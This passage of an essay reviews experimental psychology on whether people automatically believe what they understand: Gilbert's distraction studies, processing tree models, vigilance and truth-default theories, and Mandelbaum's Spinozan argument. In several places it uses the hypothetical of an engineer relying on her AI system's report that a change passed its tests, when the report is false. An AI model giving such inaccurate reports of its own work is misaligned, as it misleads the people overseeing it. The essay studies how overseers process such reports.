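| Score on false sentences | .30 + .70 × .40 = 58% | .30 + .70 × .20 = 44% |

The extra guesses of "true" exactly make up for the lost memories of "true", so the score on true sentences stays at 65%. The score on false sentences falls by 14 points even though memory for "false" hasn't changed. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that distraction interferes with disbelief.

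This shows that people whose memory for "false" is intact can produce Gilbert's pattern of scores, and that they did so when other researchers used sentences like his. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Gilbert's laboratory in 1990.

The Hopi result is a problem for the Cartesian model too, because that model predicts that distraction should damage memory for both "true" and "false". Nadarevic and Erdfelder propose that people can tag information as either true or false but do so only when the tag is useful. Someone learning a language mostly needs the true translations, but a quiz contestant can also use the knowledge that an answer is false to rule it out.

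Nadarevic's *Effects of Statement Type and Study Context on Memory* (2025) tested this proposal in three experiments. Participants remembered "true" and "false" equally well for statements that compared two things. For definitions they remembered "true" better, but only when each participant saw a single type of statement. Telling participants that they were preparing for a quiz show or learning a foreign language strengthened this advantage.

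These findings fit the idea of optional tags, but that idea can fit many results after the fact, and it needs a way to predict which information people will find useful. According to Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, the Spinozan model requires a memory advantage for "false", but most earlier studies found either no difference or an advantage for "true".

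Under the same kind of model, the early warning in the study of smiling men may also have failed because people forgot it, even if it stopped them from accepting a claim when they read it. In *The timing of fact-checking feedback and its consequences for underlying memory processes*, Nadarevic and Fazio showed people a series of product claims, with the result of a fact check either before or after each one. People who saw the result afterwards remembered both the claim and the result better. Nadarevic and Fazio suggest that people who already know the result may think less about the claim and may connect the two less firmly in memory.

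### What a guess of "true" might mean

Defenders of automatic belief can question the word "guess". A processing tree model counts any answer given without memory of the feedback as a guess. Suppose a Spinozan participant reads that Gaton jam has no additives, marks the claim false, and then loses the mark. When she sees the claim again, it looks true, and she answers "true" without feeling that she is guessing. The model would still count her answer as a guess. A high value of a_true could therefore reflect acceptance rather than guessing in the ordinary sense.

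This reply works well for the mostly-true group, but the mostly-false group is a problem for it. When people in that group recognised a claim and thought it had carried a badge, but had forgotten what the badge was, they answered "false" about three times out of four. If every unmarked claim looked true to them, they should have leaned towards "true".

The unchecked claims raise the same difficulty. Nadarevic and Bell's estimates imply that people in the mostly-true group remembered an unchecked claim as confirmed about 21% of the time and as refuted about 10% of the time. In the mostly-false group, the figures were about 9% and 25%. Nobody had told either group whether these claims were true, and people erred more often in the direction that matched what they had learned about the other claims.

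Acceptance could still be compulsory. The mostly-false group may have accepted each claim on reading it, then overruled that acceptance later by reasoning that most of the claims were false. A memory test several minutes later can't rule this out, but it can't provide evidence for it either, because the acceptance would leave no trace in the answers. The results fit more easily with the milder view that acceptance is a default people can change, because being told that most claims are false could change the default. But a default that follows the odds this closely is very hard to distinguish from an informed guess.

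Confidence might help to distinguish belief from guessing, since people should be less sure of a guess. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, gave 248 people a story about an everyday event, such as friends having dinner, in which the colour of the text showed whether each sentence was true or false. Participants later mistook false sentences for true far more often than true sentences for false. They were also more confident in the first kind of mistake than in the second, and about as confident in it as in their correct answers.

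These people may have been guessing, although at first sight they believed the false sentences. In each story, 30 of the 40 sentences were true, and Antes and colleagues didn't separate memory from guessing. A reader who has forgotten the colour of a sentence but remembers that most of them were true has good reason to answer "true" and to be about 75% sure. That is close to the average confidence rating in the whole study, which was a little under 80% on a six-step scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100%. Someone who wrongly answers "false" has no such reason to feel sure. Informed guessing would therefore produce both the difference in confidence and the difference in mistakes. A study with equal numbers of true and false sentences would be a better test.

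The other reply concerns the 1993 experiment in which participants chose prison terms for two robbers. A processing tree model analyses answers to questions about labels, such as "Was this claim true, false or unchecked?" A prison term isn't that kind of answer, and the studies by Nadarevic and her colleagues don't reanalyse the prison terms. Pantazi and colleagues point to a longer line of research in which people based judgments on information they knew an experimenter had declared false.

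Guessing could still have played a part. A participant who had forgotten that a sentence was red might have assumed, without asking himself, that it was probably true. If so, he didn't accept the sentence by understanding it, and his case doesn't support the first premise of the argument about overseers. But he did act on a false sentence after forgetting it was false, and he relied on his expectation about how much of the report was true. An engineer who expects her AI system's reports to be accurate would rely on the same kind of expectation.

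## Whether content and source are checked during reading

An engineer who reads that a change has passed its tests already knows something about the software and the system that wrote the report. If people automatically believe what they understand, she can use that knowledge to judge the claim only after she has accepted it.

Gilbert's nonsense sentences gave participants nothing to check and came from no particular speaker. Later researchers used statements that readers could evaluate, or gave readers some reason to trust or distrust the source.

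### When "false" tells the reader something

Suppose someone hears that George owns a television, and then learns that this is false. She has learned something about George, because most people own one. If she had heard instead that he walks barefoot to work, and then learned that this was false, she would have learned almost nothing about him, since few people do.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov argued in *Believe It or Not* that people may store these two falsehoods differently. A reader can remember the first without a "false" tag, as a fact about George, perhaps that he is unusual or bookish. With the second, she can store only the sentence and the word "false", and she may not remember the word if something distracts her. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor is like the second case.

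To test this, they asked 18 people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they would learn about an anonymous 30-year-old from each of 100 statements. They then chose 48 statements in four groups of 12.

| Example from the group | Group's average rating if true | Group's average rating if false |
|---|---|---|
| "is a liberal" | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| "walks barefoot to work" | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| "owns a television" | 1.0 | 4.8 |
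| "drinks tea for breakfast" | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Twenty Princeton students saw each statement for four seconds beneath a photograph of a face and were told at the same time whether it was true of that person. After half the statements, they heard a tone and had to say whether it was high or low. Later they saw the faces and statements again and had to recall which statements had been true.

For statements that are uninformative when false, the tone reproduced Gilbert's pattern. Students mistook more false statements for true with the tone, but remembered true ones as well as without it (p < .001 for the asymmetry). For statements that are informative when false, the tone had no detectable effect on how students remembered true or false statements. The difference between the two kinds of statement was significant (p = .005).

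Students could answer only "true" or "false", so some of their errors were probably guesses. But a general habit of guessing "true" would have produced the asymmetry for both kinds of statement, unless the tone made students forget the labels of one kind more than the other. Defenders of automatic belief have a stronger objection, which is that students saw the label for four seconds before the tone, whereas in the Hopi study the tone came less than a second after the word "false". Four seconds is long enough to accept that someone is a liberal, reject it, and conclude that she is probably a conservative. The experiment shows that some falsehoods are easy to reject, but students may still have accepted them first.

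Hasson and colleagues' second experiment is harder to answer in this way. Sixteen students again saw faces and statements, but for half of the statements they weren't told until later whether the statement was true. After each statement, a string of letters flashed for a quarter of a second, and the students had to decide whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought it to mind, so a student who takes "This person thinks that things turn out for the best" to be true should be quick to recognise "optimist".

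Students recognised such words in 626 milliseconds after a statement with the verdict "true", 721 after one with the verdict "false" and 698 after one with no verdict. On the Spinozan model, a statement that nobody has rejected counts as true, so the students should have been about as fast without a verdict as with the verdict "true", but they were significantly slower.

This study is small and measures how easily a word comes to mind, which isn't quite the same as acceptance. The word "true" might bring "optimist" to mind more strongly even for someone who had already accepted the statement. The experiment also weakens one explanation of the earlier result, which is that people convert a false statement into its opposite. If the students had done this, they should have recognised "pessimist" faster after the false statement, and they didn't. Hasson and colleagues suggest that the students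 formed a general impression of the person without working out a specific description.

### Sentences that contradict what readers know

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann repeated the Hopi study with statements about the real world. They chose some that people had firm beliefs about, such as "Soft soap is edible", and others that people knew little about, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur". Thirty-six psychology students studied 96 statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false", and heard a tone during half of these verdicts. They then answered questions about the statements under time pressure.

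| Correct answers about false statements | No tone | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Readers know little about the subject | 55% | 45% |
| Readers have firm beliefs | 83% | 79% |

The tone had no detectable effect on answers about true statements. It made answers about false statements worse when students knew little about the subject (p < .01), but the four-point drop for statements that contradicted firm beliefs was not quite statistically significant.

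A student could have answered "Is soft soap edible?" from general knowledge, whatever had happened when she studied the statement. To address this, Richter and colleagues also asked about statements the students hadn't studied, and varied the time allowed for an answer from about 1.4 to 2.4 seconds. Shorter limits hurt performance least when students had firm beliefs about a statement and had also studied it. This suggests they had done some of the checking while they studied. Familiar wording alone can't explain the result, because studying statements they knew little about didn't reduce the effect of shorter limits.

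Richter and colleagues then looked for signs of checking in people who had no reason to check. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and are slower when the word names a different colour, because they can't help reading it. Thirty-two students saw three-word German sentences one word at a time and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly. The truth of the sentence didn't matter for the task, but if people automatically react to a false sentence with something like "no", they should be slower to answer "yes, the spelling is correct".

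Isberner and Richter, in *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, applied the same method to everyday events. Participants read "Frank has a broken pipe. He calls the plumber", or a version in which Frank has a broken leg. In one experiment, 70 students judged the spelling of the last word. In another, 67 students only had to say whether the word had changed colour, and the words went by at 300 milliseconds each, which left little time to think.

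| Average response time in milliseconds | "Yes" after a true or plausible sentence | "Yes" after a false or implausible one | "No" after a true or plausible sentence | "No" after a false or implausible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, known facts | 744 | 893 | 682 | 729 |
| Spelling, everyday events | 990 | 1,103 | 934 | 968 |
| Colour change, everyday events | 654 | 685 | 667 | 670 |

In each experiment, a false or implausible sentence delayed "yes" more than "no". The pattern is clearest in the colour task, where "no" answers took the same time either way, but the effect there is also the smallest. It was significant in two of the three analyses that Isberner and Richter ran, but not in the one that treated the sentences as the sample (p = .11). They also checked whether people were just reacting to an unexpected word, by replacing "plumber" with the less predictable "tradesman"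 in some versions. If surprise were the cause, the delay should have been larger for the more predictable word, but it was not.

People were no faster to say "no" after an implausible sentence. Isberner and Richter suggest that readers may accept such a sentence less readily without rejecting it outright, since Frank could have a reason for calling a plumber about his leg.

Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, doubted that this checking is fully automatic, because pressing buttons for "correct" and "wrong" may itself prompt people to evaluate what they read. They also pointed out that the false sentences in the first spelling experiment paired words that fit together badly, so participants may have been reacting to the mismatched words. None of those sentences contained "not", which can make a sentence with mismatched words true, as in "A robin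 is not a truck".

They therefore included "not" in half of their sentences, and had participants respond to the word "true" or "false" after each one. Participants responded faster when the word matched the sentence if other trials in the session had them judge whether sentences were true, but not if those trials only had them compare sentences. Similarly, in recordings of brain activity, false sentences produced a distinctive signal half a second to a second after the last word, but only in participants who were also judging truth. Mismatched words produced a different signal in both groups.

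Later results fall between these positions. Isberner and Richter (2014), in *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?*, found that people checked sentences even when the task didn't encourage it, as long as they had to process the meaning. *An inkblot for beliefs*, which introduced an indirect measure of belief, also found signs of checking in people who weren't trying to judge truth, and much larger effects in people who were. Readers probably check what they read to some extent by default, and check a good deal more when they are looking for errors.

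These experiments don't rule out that acceptance comes first. Even the fastest responses came more than half a second after the last word, so a very short period of acceptance could have preceded them. The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that rejection takes effort, which is part of the second premise in the argument about overseers. People seem able to reject "Soft soap is edible" quickly, while busy, and without having decided to evaluate it. But they can do this only when a statement conflicts with something they know well. The engineer has no prior knowledge of whether this morning's tests passed, so for her the false report is more like the sentence about toothpaste.

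### Claims that are merely implausible

Readers often don't know whether a new claim is true but find it likely or unlikely. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) used claims of this kind in a preregistered repeat of the Hopi study. Participants memorised five digits while taking in each verdict. They correctly identified true claims more often than false ones when the claims were plausible, as Gilbert would have expected, but the trend reversed when the claims were implausible. Vorms and colleagues concluded that people seem to encode implausible statements as false from the start. The Spinozan model doesn't allow this, because on that model plausibility can't matter until after acceptance.

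However, the reversal was weaker than the original effect, and Ford and Nadarevic describe it as only a trend. They ran a larger experiment with 328 people in the United States, using claims about laws, customs and countries whose truth or falsity few people knew. The claims included implausible true ones, such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", and plausible false ones, such as "Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers". Each claim appeared for four seconds, followed by "true", "false" or a question mark, and participants had no second task.

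Ford and Nadarevic had planned to count correct verdicts only among the claims that a participant recognised. On this measure, plausibility did not significantly change the balance between correct "true" and correct "false" verdicts (p = .135). They then used the measure from the earlier study, which counts all the claims participants had studied, including those they failed to recognise, and found the expected interaction (p = .005).

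The replication therefore succeeded only on the second measure, which mixes memory for verdicts with memory for the claims themselves. Even on that measure, the evidence was clear only for plausible claims, where people identified true ones more often than false ones (p = .003). They identified implausible false claims more often than implausible true ones, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = .459).

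Ford and Nadarevic also fitted a processing tree model to separate memory from guessing. The last two rows of this table come from putting their estimates into the formula for the jam claims.

| | Plausible claims | Implausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed "true" (claim recognised, verdict forgotten) | 54% | 29% |
| Guessed "true" (claim not recognised) | 65% | 36% |
| Remembered the verdict "true" | 73% | 77% |
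| Remembered the verdict "false" | 76% | 62% |
| Called a false claim true | about 10% | about 7% |
| Called a true claim false | about 7% | about 11% |

The mistakes followed plausibility because people guessed based on how plausible a claim seemed. Memory, if anything, had the opposite effect, since people remembered surprising verdicts better. They were more likely to remember that an implausible claim was true than that it was false, and slightly more likely to remember that a plausible claim was false than that it was true.

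These figures are hard to explain with the Spinozan model. Under that model, someone who has lost a "false" tag should believe the claim, however odd it sounds. But when people thought an implausible claim had carried a verdict and couldn't remember which, they guessed "false" about 70% of the time. Participants also remembered "true" verdicts on these claims better than "false" ones, although the model has no "true" tag.

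The figures also don't show that people encode implausible claims as false. Participants leaned towards "false" when guessing during the test, and people can judge plausibility then as easily as while reading. The digit-memorising participants in the 2022 study may also have judged plausibility during the test. Ford and Nadarevic didn't distract their participants, so they didn't test whether a second task changes what people encode.

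If distracted people fall back on plausibility, those in the Princeton study should have leaned towards "false" more for unlikely statements, such as that someone walks barefoot to work, than for ordinary ones, such as that someone drinks tea for breakfast. Hasson and colleagues found no reliable difference, but each student saw only three statements of each kind in each condition, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

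### Who is speaking

A listener can also evaluate the speaker. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues proposed that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others compare what she says with what the listener already believes. Richter and Rapp list this proposal among those that treat understanding and checking as parts of one process.

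Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they still watch each other a little and pay closer attention when someone moves oddly.

Their main argument is evolutionary. People will keep listening to each other only if listening benefits them on average. If understanding a sentence meant believing it, speakers could plant whatever beliefs suited them, and listeners would be better off ignoring everyone. Since people do listen, they must have some defence against being misled. This is a good argument against lasting gullibility but a much weaker one against momentary acceptance, because a defence that started half a second late would usually be good enough.

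Hugo Mercier, one of the six colleagues, has collected evidence that people are hard to fool. In a 2017 review, *How Gullible Are We?*, he concluded that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising generally do little to change people's minds, and that the false claims people accept mostly fit what they already think. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that openness to other people's claims depends on the more sophisticated checks, so disrupting those checks should make people more stubborn, whereas Gilbert would expect them to become more credulous.

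Even young children take a speaker's record into account. *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) found that four-year-olds preferred to learn new words from someone who had named familiar objects correctly. Adults seem to rely on the source mainly when they can't judge the content. In *When does source information help?* (2020), participants were more likely to rate a statement as true if it came from a competent source, but the source mattered much more when they were uncertain than when the statement was clearly true or false. Wertgen argues in a dissertation that plausibility is the main criterion and the source's credibility an additional one.

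Ratings and choices come after understanding, so they can't show whether the source matters during it. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) that comes closer to testing this. Participants first learned to associate round-eyed faces with true messages and narrow-eyed faces with false ones, or the other way round. They then saw one of these faces, followed by two words a tenth of a second apart, and had to say quickly whether the second word was an adjective or a noun. After a face they distrusted, the first word helped them more when the two words had opposite meanings, such as "hollow" and "full", than when they had similar meanings. Distrust seems to bring contrary ideas to mind almost at once. However, the experiment used only single words, and thinking of "full" after seeing "hollow" doesn't amount to rejecting a claim.

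The most serious evidence against vigilance is the French version of the robbery experiment, in which false details swayed even undistracted listeners. Pantazi and colleagues had used a separate voice for the false statements, which is about as clear a cue as a source can provide. Participants may have been vigilant while listening, knowing which voice to distrust, and later forgotten which voice had said what. But vigilance is of limited use if people no longer know which statements to distrust when they make a decision.

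Mercier's evidence is also limited because it concerns attempts to change what people buy or how they vote. A person can accept a factual claim in an advertisement without wanting the product, so resistance to this kind of persuasion is weak evidence about what happens in the first second of reading.

People seldom seem to check what they hear, and Timothy Levine's truth-default theory starts from this. According to the theory, listeners believe what they are told until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a warning from a third person or a claim that contradicts known facts. Levine thinks this default serves people well, because most people rarely lie and a small number of liars tell a large share of the lies.

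Without mentioning lies, Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, asked people to write down their thoughts about what they had heard. Few brought up whether the speaker was honest. People also do badly when researchers ask them to spot lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

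Trusting everyone can be sensible when most statements are honest. Suppose 90% of what someone hears is honest. If she judges each statement with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, 61% for honest statements and 47% for lies, she will be right about 60% of the time (.9 × 61% + .1 × 47%), compared with 90% if she believes everybody. But she would then believe every lie, which may do more harm than good if lies are rare but very harmful.

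Levine's theory is difficult to test because almost anything might count as a trigger. A defender can explain a listener's suspicion by saying that something triggered it, and a lack of suspicion by saying that the trigger was too weak. To test the theory, researchers would need to specify the triggers in advance.

Truth-default theory also has an internal tension, because it seems to need some vigilance in the background. A claim that contradicts known facts can't arouse suspicion unless the listener has compared it with those facts, at least roughly. The experiments on spelling and colour suggest that people make such comparisons without intending to, and people wouldn't mention these comparisons if asked to list their thoughts. Sperber and colleagues allow that people trust by default while staying vigilant. The two camps disagree mainly about how sensitive the background check is.

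### Telling a default from a compulsion

A person who trusts by default and a person who cannot help believing what they understand would behave alike in most conversations. But only the first should become less trusting when false statements are common, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when something about the speaker or the claim looks wrong. For example, someone about to buy a used car should be slower to accept that it has never been in an accident than a passer-by who overhears the same sentence.

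People's answers shift with the plausibility of a statement, the competence of its source, and the share of statements that are false, as in the experiment with mostly true and mostly false advertisements. Much less of the evidence concerns what people stand to lose by being wrong, and students lost nothing by wrongly believing that a twyrin was a doctor.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini defend the Spinozan side by saying that people often believe things without considering how plausible they are or how reliable the source is. This may well be true, but we would also expect it if belief were only a default.

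However, if a cue changes readers' answers, that doesn't show that they checked the claims while reading. A reader might accept every claim at first and then use the cue to correct herself, or, as Street and Kingstone hold, she might be undecided and use the cue to guess.

The most informative test would combine a warning with distraction. A reader would learn that a system's reports are often wrong, then read one while busy with something else. If her trust is a default, the warning will already have lowered it, so she has less to undo and distraction should do less harm. If acceptance is compulsory, the warning only gives her a reason to go back and reject the report, and distraction should stop her from doing so. Gilbert's study of smiling men had roughly this design but was too small to give a clear answer.

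## The case for automatic belief after the criticisms

In 1985, five years before Gilbert's study of smiling men, three psychologists tried warning people in advance in an experiment that used suicide notes. Mandelbaum bases much of the case for compulsory acceptance on that experiment.

In an earlier version by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants saw 25 pairs of notes and had to say which note in each pair was real. The experimenters told them how many they had got right, such as 24 or only 7. Even after the experimenters admitted making up the scores, participants went on thinking that they were better or worse than average at spotting real notes. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff instead told participants beforehand that the feedback would be false. The warning made no difference, and participants' estimates of their own ability still followed the feedback.

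Mandelbaum thinks the result counts against the milder view as well as the Cartesian one, because if acceptance were a default that people can change, this warning should have changed it. But the participants had to estimate their own ability with little to go on except a number they had just heard. They might have started from that number without ever believing it, so the study doesn't rule out guessing.

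### The argument of *Thinking is Believing*

Mandelbaum presents automatic belief as a hypothesis that deserves to be taken seriously, and stops short of calling it established. In outline, the argument is:

1. A belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Perception can produce it, it serves as a premise in inference, and it combines with desires to cause behaviour.
2. Merely considering a statement produces a state with this role, even in people who know that the statement is false.
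3. Distraction interferes with rejecting a statement but not with accepting it.
4. No rival theory explains these findings along with several other puzzles about how people think.

Therefore, considering a statement is enough for believing it.

Premise 1 comes from psychofunctionalism, the view that psychologists discover what a mental state is by finding out what it does. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, compare beliefs to gold. People picked out gold by its looks long before chemists found out what it was. If belief is like this, someone can be confident that she doesn't believe a claim and be wrong.

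The main support for premise 2 is the sentencing experiment, in which the invented details also affected distracted participants' ratings of how likeable and dangerous each robber was. Mandelbaum argues that people who had merely stored these details could have repeated them, but wouldn't have drawn all these conclusions from them.

Premise 3 rests on the Hopi study and others like it, where guessing remains a serious alternative explanation. Mandelbaum adds research on personality questionnaires. Knowles and Condon timed people as they answered 100 items, and those who said "yes" to 53 or more answered faster than everyone else. In a related study, people said "yes" more often when they also had to pick out piano notes from background music. This fits the idea that "no" takes an extra step. However, there were no correct answers to check the responses against, and a busy person may say "yes"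 just to get to the next question, so the study can't separate belief from a habit of answering "yes".

One of the puzzles in premise 4 is anchoring, the effect of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. People who first consider whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 then guess that he died at 50. If the number is 140, they guess 67. (He died at 78.) Mandelbaum's explanation is that considering an age makes people believe it, and they then look for evidence to support it. But someone who believed that Gandhi died at 9 should have answered "9". The guess of 50 suggests that people knew 9 was far too low but didn't move far enough away from it.

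Mandelbaum also holds that negating a thought partly consists in rejecting it, so a reader has to process a negative sentence as a positive one first. Hasson and Glucksberg found some evidence of this. People were quicker to recognise the word "clumsy" after reading "Surgeons aren't butchers", just as they were after "Surgeons are butchers", and the negation took between half a second and a second to have an effect. This shows that readers call to mind what a sentence denies, but not whether they believe it in the meantime.

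### Acceptance as the mind's resting state

Porot and Mandelbaum later proposed, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, that the mind has no mechanism for accepting claims. Acceptance is the default state, so any thought with a truth value counts as accepted as soon as it occurs, without effort. A separate system can then reject the thought after checking its plausibility, source and fit with other beliefs. People use this system only some of the time, mostly when they expect someone to attack a belief they care about.

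The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites Mandelbaum and a recent paper by Pion and colleagues, adds that people can accept several claims in parallel. If so, an editor who reads a paragraph with five errors would accept all five at once and then have to reject them one at a time.

This version leaves room for much of what vigilance theorists have found. Porot and Mandelbaum agree with them that people can be shrewd about sources and implausible claims, but disagree about whether this shrewdness operates before or after belief. They also accept that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly. This helps them explain the experiments on soft soap and broken pipes, but it weakens premise 3, because distraction won't always interfere with rejection if rejection is sometimes quick and easy.

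### Paper dogs, novels and proofs

Few people will feel that they have ever believed that dogs are made of paper, even while reading this sentence. Mandelbaum, whose example this is, answers that people can't observe their beliefs directly. They notice their conscious judgment that dogs aren't made of paper, which they reach before the belief has had time to affect anything they do. A less ridiculous claim might have some effect. He suggests that someone who has just considered "all dogs carry deadly viruses" would probably sweat slightly if a dog appeared.

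Perhaps she would, but people also sweat at horror films. Mandelbaum lists fear of fictional monsters among the things his theory can help explain, so he might count that sweating as a sign of belief too. Neither case will persuade anyone who thinks fear can arise without belief.

"2+2=3" is a harder case because its readers already believe that 2+2=4, so the theory implies that they briefly hold both beliefs. Porot and Mandelbaum can accept this because they think the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which are internally consistent but can contradict each other. Different fragments guide behaviour in different situations. For example, a man at work might agree to lunch on Tuesday even though, at home, he knows he has a dentist appointment then.

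If people automatically believed "2+2=3" when they read it, the false belief would have to disappear almost as soon as it formed, because reading it immediately brings the right answer to mind. *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) explains that people have to resolve a contradiction when the mental fragments containing the two beliefs are active at the same time.

Bongiorno cites several studies in which stories changed readers' beliefs about the real world. This evidence seems more promising for the theory, but if a novel about a dragon puts a real city in the wrong country, a reader may believe the error because she assumes that the author got the geography right. Her mistake doesn't show that she also believed in the dragon, whereas Mandelbaum's theory requires her to believe in it and reject it again on every page where it appears.

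Supposing something for the sake of argument raises a difficulty for premise 1. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. She can reason from this supposition as well as from any belief. If that were enough to make it a belief, supposing would be believing by definition, and nobody would need an experiment to show it. But unlike a belief, she uses the supposition's consequences only in the proof and wouldn't bet money on them. So Mandelbaum needs evidence that claims people merely consider also affect what they do, and the prison terms are the best evidence of this kind.

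Mandelbaum opens his paper with another case, a list of sentences that a speaker calls false before reading them out. The commonsense view is that listeners won't believe any of them. Besides the suicide notes, the closest test is the French version of the robbery experiment, in which listeners knew beforehand which voice to distrust. But its results don't show whether listeners accepted the false details when they heard them or later lost track of which voice had given them.

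### Beliefs that last milliseconds

If a reader accepts "2+2=3" for a few hundredths of a second and then rejects it, did she believe it? Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree. He says considering a claim raises a person's confidence in it roughly to the level at which it would generally affect her behaviour, given suitable desires. On this account, the brief acceptance counts as a belief because of how it would have affected her behaviour if it had lasted.

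He also argues that people can have beliefs they disown. For example, Fred, a thin man in his thirties, looks down in the shower and decides that he has a beer gut. His friends tell him that he doesn't, and he sincerely agrees. Yet he still turns sideways in front of mirrors, hesitates over the fried chicken and buys baggy shirts. Part of Fred arguably still believes he has a beer gut.

But Fred's belief lasts, and it shapes what he does every day. His case is good evidence that a person can be wrong about what he believes, but it isn't evidence about states too brief to affect behavior. It seems better to call those states acceptance. The engineer who tells a customer that the release is fully tested has a belief like Fred's. If she had accepted the claim for only a tenth of a second, it would not have affected what she told the customer.

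The brevity of these states also makes the theory hard to refute. When someone shows no sign of believing a claim, a defender can always say that the person believed it only briefly or weakly. But Mandelbaum does make some risky predictions. For example, he predicts that brain damage may leave people able to believe claims but unable to reject them, and he reports that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex do seem to have trouble rejecting information. He also predicts that no patient will be able to understand a claim but unable to believe it. A single clear case of such a patient would count heavily against him.

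He also predicts that distraction will not interfere with acceptance, but the evidence on this is less favorable. In Nadarevic and Erdfelder's experiments, interruptions impaired people's memory for the verdict "true". A defender could object that remembering a verdict isn't the same as accepting a claim, but the same objection applies to the Hopi study, which also tested memory for verdicts.

### Peters's objections

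Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, points out that most of Mandelbaum's evidence comes from people who were distracted or in a hurry. Perhaps people stay neutral about a claim until the strain on their attention passes some threshold, and then accept it. If so, Gilbert's results would look the same, but a reader under less strain could understand a claim without believing it.

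The best reply to this draws on Pantazi and colleagues, who found a year later that false details influenced even people who weren't distracted. If strain turned neutral understanding into acceptance, the details shouldn't have influenced these people. Defenders of automatic belief then have to explain why people who had time to reject the false details didn't. Porot and Mandelbaum partly answer this by saying that people use their ability to reject claims worryingly rarely. However, the participants knew which details were false and had been told to judge a crime, so it's hard to think of a situation that would give them more reason to use that ability.

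Peters also argues that people can reject claims automatically, and cites the spelling experiments. Participants in those experiments had no reason to evaluate the sentences, and people generally avoid mental effort when they can, so Peters thinks they probably rejected the false sentences without effort.

His remaining objection, that people can stay neutral, relies partly on Hasson and colleagues. They found that distraction doesn't harm memory for false claims whose falsity is informative, such as the claim that someone owns a television. Mandelbaum had already replied to this finding. He suggests that students thought longer about these claims. Hearing that a woman has no television makes people wonder whether she is poor, or a professor, or living in the woods, and people remember what they have thought about. He also asks how the mind could know whether a claim would be informative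 if false before considering it.

This explanation of the memory results is plausible, but it doesn't explain the word-recognition experiment that Peters uses, in which students responded differently to a statement without a verdict than to a true one.

### Newer evidence, and whether it rules out guessing

The first two experiments by Pantazi and colleagues, like Gilbert's, used more true statements than false ones, so participants who forgot a label had some reason to guess "true". A third experiment used equal numbers of each, and 43 people listened without distraction. They still judged the criminal more severely when the false details made his crime look worse, with average ratings of 5.7 against 4.7 on 11-point scales. They also mistook false statements for true more often than true ones for false.

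This makes it unlikely that participants were guessing from the proportion of true statements in the reports. They may still have guessed from a general expectation that most statements are true, and Pantazi and colleagues didn't use a model to separate memory from guesses. Participants did call new statements "false" more often than "true", but, as the researchers point out, a new statement may seem false because it is unfamiliar.

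In a fourth experiment, another 43 people read a short summary of each crime and then saw further statements one at a time, each labeled "true" or "false". Overall, they mistook false statements for true no more often than true ones for false. Reading these statements required understanding them, so if understanding produced the bias, it should have appeared here too. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that the bias arises later, when people separate a statement from its label in memory or stop paying attention to the label. A story may make this more likely because each detail becomes part of a whole.

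Gilbert's supporters could fairly object that some participants in the printed version of the study may have largely ignored the distracting digit task, since participants responded correctly on only 18% of its trials. But in the spoken version, where the distraction was counting verbs, listeners reported about 70% of them, and distraction didn't increase the influence of false details either.

Antes and colleagues also varied how easily readers could tell the coloured labels apart. About half of the participants saw grey and purple text, and the rest saw grey and a similar blue. If only rejection takes effort, the similar colours should have caused errors mainly for false sentences. Instead, participants who saw the similar colours did slightly worse on both true and false sentences, with 49% correct compared with 53%. Participants confused true and false about equally often in the two conditions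 (25% and 24%). These scores also reflect both memory and guessing.

Brain imaging offers a different kind of evidence. In *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned 70 people while they played a kind of shell game. The game led them to believe, for instance, that a dog was hiding in the upper right corner, to want it to be there, or just to think about it being there. The right inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain, was more active when people thought about an object being somewhere without believing it was there, whether or not a reward gave them a reason to want it there. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that people believe their thoughts by default, and that the extra activity comes from holding back that belief.

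This result is some of the better evidence on the Spinozan side, because it is unlikely to come from people guessing about a label they had forgotten. But keeping a possibility in mind while remembering that it is only a possibility might take effort on any theory. So the comparison shows that thinking without believing involves something extra, but not that the thought started out as a belief.

A study of children, presented at a conference in 2026, used Gilbert's method again. Researchers told 117 children aged three to eight about "modis", an invented kind of animal. A novice made a statement such as "Modis are friendly", and an expert answered "Yes, that's right!" or "No, that's wrong!" The children heard 12 such statements, half of which the expert denied, and then took a memory test of yes-or-no questions about them. Two months later they took the memory test again, along with a test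 of executive function, the ability to control one's attention and impulses.

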